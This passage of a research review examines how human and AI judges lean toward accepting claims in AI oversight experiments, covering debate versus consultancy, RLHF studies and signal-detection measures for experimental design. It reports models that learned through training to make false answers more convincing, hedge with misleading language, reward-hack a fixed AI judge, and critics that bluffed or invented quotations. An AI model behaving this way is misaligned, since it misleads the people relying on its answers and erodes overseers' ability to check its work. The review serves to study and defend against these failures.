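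Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the difference was larger for those with mainstream views (71 against 56 per cent) than for sceptics (69 against 64 per cent, not a significant difference). The two groups did about equally well with debate, so the contrast comes from consultancy. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges agreed in 71 per cent of sessions and sceptics in 53 per cent. Both groups usually agreed when the consultant was right. Half of the judges who started out right gave up their answer when a wrong consultant contradicted them.

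The judges' stated probabilities were also more accurate after debate (Brier score 0.231) than after consultancy (0.335). Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the judges did worse than that after consultancy and only a little better after debate. Even after debate, they remained overconfident when they were most certain.

Because each of the 68 participants judged many claims, the 896 judgments are weaker evidence than 896 independent ones would be. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* puts debate's advantage at 4 to 10 per cent across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, so ten points is the top of the range.

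### A larger group of judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

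Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy it barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although Carro and colleagues report that participants became more confident.

This comparison is weaker than the total of 507 suggests. Judging from the percentages, only about 92 people took part in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance, and 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower. If that was partly bad luck, some of its members would probably have corrected themselves after reading almost anything. Participants who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic reached a similar accuracy, 58.4 per cent, but this was not significantly above chance either.

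The evidence is more convincing when the debate group is combined with participants who read a debate before discussing it with others. The combined group was right 61 per cent of the time after the debate, and those who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues then sorted existing judgments into groups and counted votes, giving more weight to more confident judges. Group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result in the paper. An unweighted vote reached 62.5 per cent. Both figures reuse the data behind the debate result, so they don't confirm it independently. They are also about what we would expect from combining separate opinions. If three independent judges are each right 61 per cent of the time, their majority is right 66 per cent of the time.

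Voting works here because different judges make different mistakes. If judges shared a lean towards accepting claims, voting would increase false positives. If three people each accept a wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, as in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, their majority accepts it 69 per cent of the time. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues took the majority of repeated verdicts from one AI judge, accuracy rose by four points in debate and fell slightly in consultancy.

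The participants all spoke English as a first language and came from one recruitment website. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them, and the questions required specialist knowledge more than long reasoning. AI judges did not show the same benefit as people. Debate raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others, so experiments with AI judges can't replace experiments with people.

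### Speaking order and presentation

The judge may also favour a debater for reasons that have nothing to do with either claim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation unrelated to the evidence moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points.

Speaking order may matter even more. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side defending the truth spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which the true side spoke second may have been harder. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, found that swapping the two positions made little difference to people who read the debates.

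An experimenter can show half of the judges one speaking order and the other half the reverse, as Carro and colleagues did. Speaking order then doesn't help the true or false side on average, but individual judges can still choose the wrong answer because of who spoke first.

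## What happens when a model is trained on judgments that lean toward "true"?

In the experiments described so far, a judge who accepted a false claim spoiled only one result. When a developer trains a model on people's verdicts, each verdict also affects what the model writes later, so the model can learn which false claims people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) first measured this effect directly. The share of the models' wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after training. A later review of the code raises doubts about whether the training was typical.

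### How approval becomes a reward

Developers want correct answers, but RLHF only trains a model to raise its score from the reward model, the second model that has learned to predict people's judgments. Nobody checks during training whether an answer is true. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish between an answer's correctness, a person's approval of it and the reward model's score.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the judge accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability that the judge accepts, which is the hit rate for a true answer and the false-positive rate for a false one. A model can answer that the baby's blood is too alkaline, which is true, or too acidic, which is false. If the judge's hit rate is 90 per cent, the expected rewards are:

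| False-positive rate | "Too alkaline" (true) | "Too acidic" (false) | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The true answer earns a higher reward in both rows, so a model that knows the answer still learns to give it. But a model often doesn't know, and it may then gain more by arguing well than by being right. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers. If the model tries to work out the answer, it is right 60 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 40 per cent of its wrong answers, so its average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If it concentrates on making a strong case instead, it is right 50 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 70 per cent of its wrong answers, so its average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. Training therefore favours persuasion, which raises approval by ten percentage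 points and lowers accuracy by ten.

The judge in this example need not lean toward "true", since the false answers became more convincing. A lean on its own does less damage. Training algorithms typically compare an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers, so adding 0.1 to every answer's reward would not change what the model learns. A lean does harm when it narrows the gap between the rewards for true and false answers. For a judge with d′ = 1, a true answer gets 0.38 more reward than a false one if the threshold is 0, but only 0.14 more if it is −1.5, because the judge then accepts nearly everything. Correctness then affects the reward less, and style affects it relatively more.

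Developers often ask people which of two answers is better. A general lean toward accepting claims then cancels out, as it does in a debate, but people still choose the more convincing answer whether or not it is true.

A model might also learn to get high scores from the reward model without convincing people. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier system whose summaries earned high automatic scores but were so hard to read that anyone would reject them. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training also produces false answers that people accept as correct.

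### False-positive rates before and after training

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

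They trained this model, a version of Llama-2-7B, with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from people judging arguments about such questions without a time limit. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases of their own. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and the evaluators' was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

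Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had people judge the model's output from before and after training, without saying which was which. Nobody judged the same question twice. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
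| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

Wen and colleagues calculated false-positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both rates came from the same questions. Otherwise, if training had corrected the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones would have been harder to spot, and the false-positive rate would have risen even if the model argued no better. In the question-answering task there was only one wrong answer to choose, so evaluators saw the same false claim with two different arguments. The comparison shows how much the argument alone can change acceptance. The programming result is harder to interpret because two wrong programs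 can differ in what they do as well as in how they look.

With this restriction, the sample contained only 200 questions, balanced between those both versions of the model got right and those both got wrong, so each false-positive rate rests on about 100 wrong answers. If one person judged each answer, the increases could be off by about 13 points in either direction. They are still unlikely to be due to chance, because 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the trained model's output. The evaluators also did not make less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent 558 seconds on a program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training.

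To check whether rewarding approval was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted "unsure" as a rejection. In the question-answering task, the correctness reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

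### Did judges become more lenient or less discerning?

Wen and colleagues don't report hit rates, but we can work out roughly how these changed. If a share q of the answers is correct, then

$$\text{approval} = q \times \text{hit rate} + (1-q) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

$$\text{error rate} = q \times (1 - \text{hit rate}) + (1-q) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the false-positive rate. If q stays the same, the change in approval minus the change in the error rate equals 2q times the change in the hit rate. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so the hit rate hardly changed. The difference is +2.0 points with the general reward and −9.6 with the task-specific reward. If about half of the answers were correct, 2q is about 1, so these are also roughly the changes in the hit rate.

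If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more right answers too. For an evaluator who accepted 60 per cent of right answers before training, a shift in threshold large enough to raise the false-positive rate from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent would also have raised the acceptance rate for right answers to about 81 per cent. No rise close to that size occurred, so the evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

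The evaluators probably hadn't changed, since they didn't know which version had produced an answer. Only the wrong answers had become more convincing. In the bell-curve model, the curve for false claims moves toward the curve for true claims, which lowers d′. The shift also lowers c, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint has moved up. An experimenter who calculated c before and after training would see a growing lean toward "true" even though every judge kept the same threshold.

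### How well does the result hold up?

Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage, and more time would probably have lowered all the false-positive rates. It might also have narrowed the differences between them, because a reader who finishes the passage can check an argument against it. But the time limits were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the increases by themselves. Wen and colleagues point out that people who give feedback on public websites are often untrained and may spend only a minute on a judgment.

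The selection of evaluators, by contrast, may have reduced the number of false claims they accepted. Wen and colleagues initially hired 45 people for the question-answering task and dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

The payment scheme makes the stated confidence hard to interpret. For programs, a right verdict earned \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75 per cent confidence, while a wrong one earned \$1 and \$2 respectively. An evaluator who was 60 per cent sure could therefore expect \$5.80 for claiming full confidence and \$3.20 for claiming 75 per cent. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. But the scheme paid the same for correctly accepting and correctly rejecting, so it gave evaluators no reason to favour either verdict.

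Both models were small even by the standards of 2024. A larger model might get more reward from solving the problems, which would make persuasion less important, or it might argue better and mislead people more. We can't tell which from this experiment.

The most serious criticism concerns the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviews the code and concludes that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, may account for much of the result. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

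Wen and colleagues' list of training inputs suggests one way the training may have been unrealistic. For question answering, the list includes the question and the answer options but not the passage, for both the model and the task-specific reward model. If the list is complete, the reward could not depend on whether an answer fitted the passage, and the model had little to learn except how to argue. But some of its arguments quoted the passage, so it may have been given part of the text.

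These problems weaken the claim that *standard* RLHF raises false-positive rates by around 20 points. They matter less for the narrower finding that training against a flawed reward can make people more likely to accept the same false answer, because the evaluators' verdicts on those models are still valid. Researchers would need new human verdicts on models trained with corrected code to settle the size of the effect.

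*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF changed a model's use of misleading language and evaluators' satisfaction with its answers. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. On questions about products for sale, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked, which included unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, between about 4 and 10 per cent. The study did not measure whether people believed more false claims.

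### AI judges also accept too much

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI models to judge answers during training, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested how such judges err. It paired five stronger models with five weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and tested each pair in four formats: open consultancy, a debate in which a critic could object to the stronger model's answer or agree with it, and a version of each without the later speeches. False positives made up at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations. Four of the six exceptions involved the smallest judge, and the other two involved larger judges that saw an answer without any speech in its defence.

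The paper reports false positives as a share of all answers, including right ones. Dividing by the share of answers that were wrong in the debate runs gives rough false-positive rates:

| Judge and task | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programming | 42% | 42% |
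| Qwen3-4B, programming | 38% | 43% |

In open consultancy these judges accepted between 84 and 99 per cent of the right answers. Some leniency was sensible, because the stronger models were right on 60 to 74 per cent of the questions. But under the bell-curve model, four of the five judges were too lenient to get the most verdicts correct, and the smallest judge was slightly too strict.

Part of this leniency may come from the instructions. The researchers told the judge to lean toward "correct" when in doubt, and to mark an answer wrong only if there was a concrete failing case. They also told it to be sceptical. When they removed all of these instructions for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, it judged one-sided arguments more accurately, and debate's advantage fell from 14 to 7 points on a combined measure of performance for right and wrong answers.

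After reading the stronger model's defence of its answer, the two logic judges rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about 41 per cent of wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 70 per cent when it also read the defence. Adding a critic reversed much of that increase.

Debate helped only with the judges in the first three rows. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. With gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after the critic responded. These experiments measured verdicts on fixed answers, so they don't show what a model would learn from training on those verdicts.

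### Debate during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran that training at Google DeepMind for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). Reward hacking means that a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They did not update the judge during training, and they used correct answers only to measure the outcome.

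In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge verdicts that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so if six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

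Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the truth less and less, according to a correlation measure that counts correct and incorrect verdicts on both right and wrong solutions. The judge stayed the same throughout, so its performance fell because the solutions had changed. Wen and colleagues' evaluators similarly did worse on the trained model's answers. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

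Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without it. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once and asking which was better. The model exploited this judge faster than in the baseline. A general lean toward "true" cancels out when the judge compares two solutions, so it was probably not the main thing the model exploited.

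A critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The judge therefore rejected many correct solutions, replacing false positives with false negatives. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the different outcome partly to easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training.

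When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, one critique was no longer enough to keep it reliable, but letting the solver reply to the critic helped. Critics paired with this weaker judge still often bluffed and invented quotations, so the better verdicts did not show that the arguments were honest. The experiment also used mathematics, where answers are definitely right or wrong and a critic can point to a specific faulty step. It leaves open whether debate would work as well on questions of judgment, or with people as judges.

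### Leaning toward "no"

The over-acceptance in the May 2026 experiments does not mean that AI models share people's habits, so researchers cannot assume that they can study the human lean by experimenting on AI judges. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models share people's tendency to agree in surveys. Braun had the models classify legal texts and varied the wording of the question: "valid or void?", "is this valid?", "do you agree that this is valid?" and "do you disagree that this is valid?"

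In English, all five models answered "no" to the "is this" and "do you agree" versions more often than their choices between the two options would predict. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no" regardless of what it means. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

The counts for the "disagree" version, where "no" means that the model thinks the clause is valid, suggest a different reading. GPT-4o chose the option corresponding to "valid" for 63 per cent of the English texts when it saw both options. It endorsed that option for 37 per cent when asked directly, 42 per cent when asked whether it agreed and 43 per cent when asked whether it disagreed. A preference for "no" should have pushed the last figure above 63 per cent. The other four models also endorsed the suggested option less often in all three versions than when they saw both options. They seem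 to have leaned against the statement itself, which is the opposite of truth bias.

On either reading, these models differ from people, whom earlier survey research found to be about 10 per cent more likely to agree. The models are also older than the judges in the 2026 experiments, and they classified texts without hearing another AI defend an answer. An AI judge may therefore lean one way on a statement presented alone and the other way after another AI has argued for it, so experimenters need to measure its lean in the format they plan to use.

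## How can an experiment measure the lean?

An experimenter can detect a lean toward "true" only by counting accepted true claims and accepted false claims separately. For many oversight experiments, researchers publish only an accuracy figure. Wen and colleagues published false-positive rates but no hit rates. Collecting both counts takes little extra work. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the claims and deciding what the judges should expect.

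### Choosing the claims

The experimenter first has to establish which claims are true, and small mistakes in this answer key matter most when the judges are good. Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, and one in twenty of the claims marked "false" is actually true. The judge accepts nearly all of those mismarked claims, so the measured false-positive rate is 9.5 per cent, almost double the real one. For a judge who accepts 69 per cent of true claims and 31 per cent of false ones, the same faulty key adds only about two points. The people who write the key should finish it before they see the AI's answers, so that the AI's mistakes don't enter it.

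The true and false claims should then match in topic, length and difficulty. If the true claims are longer, a judge who believes long answers will appear to have some skill. The surest way to match them is to use every question twice, once with a true claim and once with a false one, so that one judge reads that the baby's blood is too acidic and another reads that it is too alkaline. *Beyond Accuracy* did something similar with AI overseers. Each of its 19 tasks had a recommendation that met all of a customer's requirements and another that broke exactly one, and the overseer saw the same evidence with either.

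An AI's natural mistakes are less closely matched, since they probably cluster on hard questions, where the judge is also weak. A matched set is therefore better for measuring the lean, while a random sample of the AI's own answers is better for estimating how many false claims the judge would accept in practice.

### What share of the claims should be false?

The precision of a false-positive rate depends on the number of false claims, however many true ones accompany them. Here is how precisely 200 independent judgments measure a false-positive rate of 40 per cent:

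| Share of claims that are false | Judgments of false claims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 30% to 50% |
| 25% | 50 | 26% to 54% |
| 10% | 20 | 19% to 61% |

With one false claim in ten, an experimenter would need 1,000 judgments to match the precision of the first row. This is the main argument for making half of the claims false.

The argument against it is that judges change their thresholds when the base rate changes. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which 57 students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. Before each block of images, the researchers told the students what share was cancerous. The students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells when the share was 10 per cent, and called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous when it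 was 90 per cent.

If "cancerous" corresponds to "true", an experiment in which nine claims in ten are true could have a false-positive rate above 50 per cent because of its base rate alone. The students judged images and no AI was involved, so the effect may be larger or smaller for an AI's claims. Some of the effect is also sensible when most claims are true. A false-positive rate measured with equal numbers of true and false claims may be far below the rate for an AI that is usually right.

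Judges also learn the base rate from experience. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Participants received feedback on one image in three. The other images, which the researchers wanted labelled, always contained 20 per cent cancerous cells. The feedback images contained 20 per cent cancerous cells for some participants and 50 per cent for others. The 50 per cent group missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images and raised more false alarms. Practice rounds can therefore set a judge's threshold before the real experiment begins. An experimenter who trains judges on half-false sets and then tests them on mostly true claims is measuring a mixture of the expectations formed in training and in the test.

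Experimenters also have to decide what to tell judges about the share of claims that are true. Wright and colleagues did not draw participants' attention to the even split of lies and truths, because they wanted to prevent strategic answers. A judge who knows that half the claims are false may start balancing "true" and "false" answers, which pushes c toward zero whatever the judge's natural lean. But a judge who is told nothing will guess a base rate, and c will then partly measure that guess. A simple safeguard is to ask judges at the end what share of the claims they thought were true. The worst choice is to tell judges that the AI is usually right and then show them a half-false set, since this makes reasonable judges look biased.

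For a comparison between two oversight methods, making half the claims false is usually the better design, because the comparison depends on detecting a difference in errors and both groups share the same expectations. Estimating how many false claims people would accept from a deployed AI requires a realistic base rate and a larger sample. An experimenter with the resources for both should run them as separate conditions. In the bell-curve model, changing the base rate should change c but not d′, so the two conditions also test the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this test on language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers told the models that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from AI. For three models, they repeated the test with the human share stated first, to control for order.

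### Recording the judgments

Each judge should answer once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. Without the first answer, the experimenter can't tell which errors the judge would have made unaided. Suppose judges accept 50 of 100 false claims, and would have accepted 35 of those unaided. The AI's answer then caused at most 15 of the errors, and a remedy for automation bias can't do much about the other 35.

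In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, with more than 41,000 human judgments. When the AI disagreed with a person's initial view, people adopted its advice 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. In the bell-curve model, this is a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. People were strict with an AI that contradicted them, even though such advice was right more often than wrong. These figures measure how readily people change their minds, and can't be used as the overall false-positive rate because they leave out every case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

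Asking for a first answer may affect the second, because people like to appear consistent. A control group that sees the AI's answer immediately would show whether this happens. If its members accept many more false claims than the people who answered twice, then asking for a first answer reduced the lean that the experiment was meant to measure.

Judges should give a probability or a confidence rating with each verdict. Asking for this seems to do little harm. In the labelling experiment by Epping and colleagues, when the feedback matched the 20 per cent base rate, individual participants missed about 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells whether they answered yes or no or gave a probability on a slider. Payment should reward honest probabilities, as a score based on squared error does.

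Before collecting data, the experimenter should register the hit rate and the false-positive rate as separate outcomes and state how large a drop in the hit rate would be acceptable for a given drop in the false-positive rate. Otherwise the experimenter may be tempted to report whichever rate improved. Recchia and colleagues found that reading two opposing arguments helped people catch the AI's errors, but they had not planned that analysis, so the evidence is weaker.

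The registration should also specify how "not sure" answers will be treated. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones and left such answers out of its sensitivity calculations. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different false-positive rates from the same data.

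### From counts to d′ and c

Suppose two groups each judge 100 true and 100 false claims. The first group uses an oversight method that makes people more lenient, and the second works without it. The first group accepts 84 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones, and the second accepts 69 of the true claims and 31 of the false ones. These are the lenient and neutral judges from earlier, but now we calculate d′ and c from the counts.

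Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-positive rate. The estimates, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses to study when language models decide to act, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function z is the inverse of Φ. It takes a share of the bell curve and returns how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for that share to lie to its left (the spreadsheet function is NORM.S.INV). For the first group, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.99 and c is −0.50. For the second, z(0.69) is 0.50 and z(0.31) is −0.50, so d′ is again 0.99 and c is 0.

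The first group is right on 134 of 200 claims (67 per cent) and the second on 138 (69 per cent). The method has raised the false-positive rate by 19 points, but a reader who saw only these accuracy figures would conclude that it makes no difference.

The formulas fail when a judge accepts all of the true claims or none of the false ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often when each judge sees few claims. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half an acceptance to each count and one claim to each total:

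$$H = \frac{\text{accepted true claims} + 0.5}{\text{true claims} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{accepted false claims} + 0.5}{\text{false claims} + 1}$$

A judge who accepts 10 of 10 true claims and 4 of 10 false ones has corrected rates of 95 and 41 per cent, which give a d′ of 1.9 and a c of −0.7. The experimenter should correct every judge's rates, even those that don't need it, so that their results are comparable. In the example with 100 claims of each kind, the correction only lowers d′ for the first group from 0.99 to 0.98.

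The correction makes the result finite, but the result then depends on how many claims the judge saw. A perfect score on 10 true claims gives a z of 1.69, and a perfect score on 100 gives 2.58. Two judges who never reject a true claim can therefore differ in d′ by 0.9 just because one saw more claims. Using harder claims, so that judges make some errors, solves this problem better than any formula.

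### How certain is the result?

If all judgments are independent, the standard error of d′ is

$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{N_T\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{N_F\,\varphi(z(F))^2}}$$

where $N_T$ and $N_F$ are the numbers of true and false claims and φ is the height of the bell curve. The standard error of c is half as large. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. For the two groups, this gives:

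| | With the method | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 84% | 69% | 15 points (3 to 27) |
| False claims accepted | 50% | 31% | 19 points (6 to 32) |
| Accuracy | 67% | 69% | −2 points (−11 to 7) |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 (−0.5 to 0.5) |
| c | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 (−0.76 to −0.23) |

The experiment is large enough to show that the method moved the threshold, but too small to show that it left sensitivity unchanged. The true difference in d′ could still plausibly be half a unit, which would be a substantial effect. Researchers who find "no significant difference in d′" should report the interval for that difference, because readers may otherwise take the result as proof that only the threshold moved.

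In a real experiment even these intervals are too narrow, because the judgments are not independent. Some judges are lenient on every claim, and some false claims fool nearly everybody. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who accepted a wrong figure ranged from 18 to 69 per cent depending on the kind of mistake. Suppose that 100 judgments of false claims come from 20 people who all judge the same five claims, and that the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same claim is 0.2. Each claim's 20 judgments then carry about as much information as four independent ones, and all 100 carry about as much as 21, so an interval of ±10 points becomes ±21. Recruiting more people to judge the same five claims would barely narrow the interval.

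A mixed model deals with both kinds of dependence. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\left(-c + d'x + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{claim}}\right)$$

where x is +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one. The term u is positive for judges who accept more than average, and v is positive for claims that seem truer than others of their kind. The model treats both as random effects, that is, as draws from a larger population of judges and claims. It can then estimate whether the result would hold for other people and other claims, which is what readers usually want to know. Adding a term for the oversight method shows whether the method moves the threshold, and letting that term interact with x shows whether it changes sensitivity. The judges' own sensitivities can also vary, which requires one more random effect.

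*Beyond Accuracy* is unusually careful about this. It has 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, so the researchers treated the task as the unit of analysis. They also fitted models with a random effect for each task, repeated the analysis without each task in turn, and ran a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks. A bootstrap repeats the analysis on many samples drawn with replacement from the real data to see how much the result varies. The resulting intervals are wide for so many judgments. For example, labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced the odds that an overseer would reject a correct recommendation, but the plausible reduction ranged from 33 to 83 per cent.

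### What confidence ratings add

With plain verdicts, each group of judges provides one hit rate and one false-positive rate. Confidence ratings provide several, because the experimenter can move the cut-off after the fact. Suppose the neutral group chooses between "surely true", "probably true", "probably false" and "surely false":

| Answers counted as acceptance | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
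|---|---|---|
| "Surely true" only | 50 | 16 |
| Also "probably true" | 69 | 31 |
| Also "probably false" | 84 | 50 |

The last row matches the lenient group's verdicts. Plotting hit rates against false-positive rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and in this example both groups lie on the same curve. They differ only in how confident they must be before they say "true". If an oversight method improved judges' sensitivity, its curve would lie above the other.

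The area under the curve (the chance that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one) doesn't depend on where judges draw the line. With d′ = 1 it is 76 per cent, the same as the accuracy the model predicts in a debate, where the judge also picks the truer-seeming of two claims. *Represented but misread* works in the opposite direction and calculates sensitivity from the area. The standard conversion is

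$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{area})$$

Experimenters can also use ratings to check the assumption of equal spread. In the table above, d′ is 0.99 in every row. If the impressions of false claims varied twice as much, the three rows would show 31, 40 and 50 false claims accepted, and the usual formula would give a d′ of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If d′ rises or falls steadily like this, the usual d′ depends on the threshold. Experimenters can then report the area under the curve, or fit a model that estimates the two spreads separately. The check requires at least three cut-offs and assumes that judges use the scale consistently.

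If judges give probabilities, the experimenter can also check their calibration. The experimenter sorts the judgments into bins, such as all claims judged 80 to 90 per cent likely to be true, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. Epping and colleagues average these gaps over all bins, weighted by the number of items in each, to get the expected calibration error. This measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so it can't by itself reveal a lean. To measure the lean, the experimenter can subtract the share of claims that are true from the average probability. If judges give an average probability of 65 per cent when half the claims are true, they lean toward "true" by 15 points. The problem with base rates affects this difference too, since judges who expected three claims in four to be true would produce such a gap without any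 fault in their reasoning.

A confident verdict isn't always right. One overseer in *Beyond Accuracy*, Qwen3-Next-80B, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected correct work and 94.9 when it accepted correct work. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 75.6 and 91.3. A rule that sent low-confidence rejections to a person would catch many of Gemma's mistaken rejections but hardly any of Qwen's.

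In a debate, a general lean toward "true" cancels out of the final verdict, so researchers can't measure it from the verdict. One proposal is to have judges rate the truth of each smaller claim made during the debate, state their confidence, and only then choose a winner. A single debate would yield perhaps a dozen judgments instead of one, and researchers could see which claims misled the judge. The proposal includes no data. Researchers would need an answer key for every claim the debaters make, including half-truths, and claims from one debate are hardly independent. Stopping to rate each claim might also make judges more careful.

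### Two experiments in which the threshold moved

In Benk and Miller's experiment on finding themes in sets of words, AI recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 to 0.34 while accuracy stayed similar. Some people saw only the recommendation, and others also received an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group used what the researchers call hypothesis-driven AI help, which let people explore the evidence for and against the theme but gave no recommendation. This lowered thresholds by a non-significant 0.09 compared with working alone.

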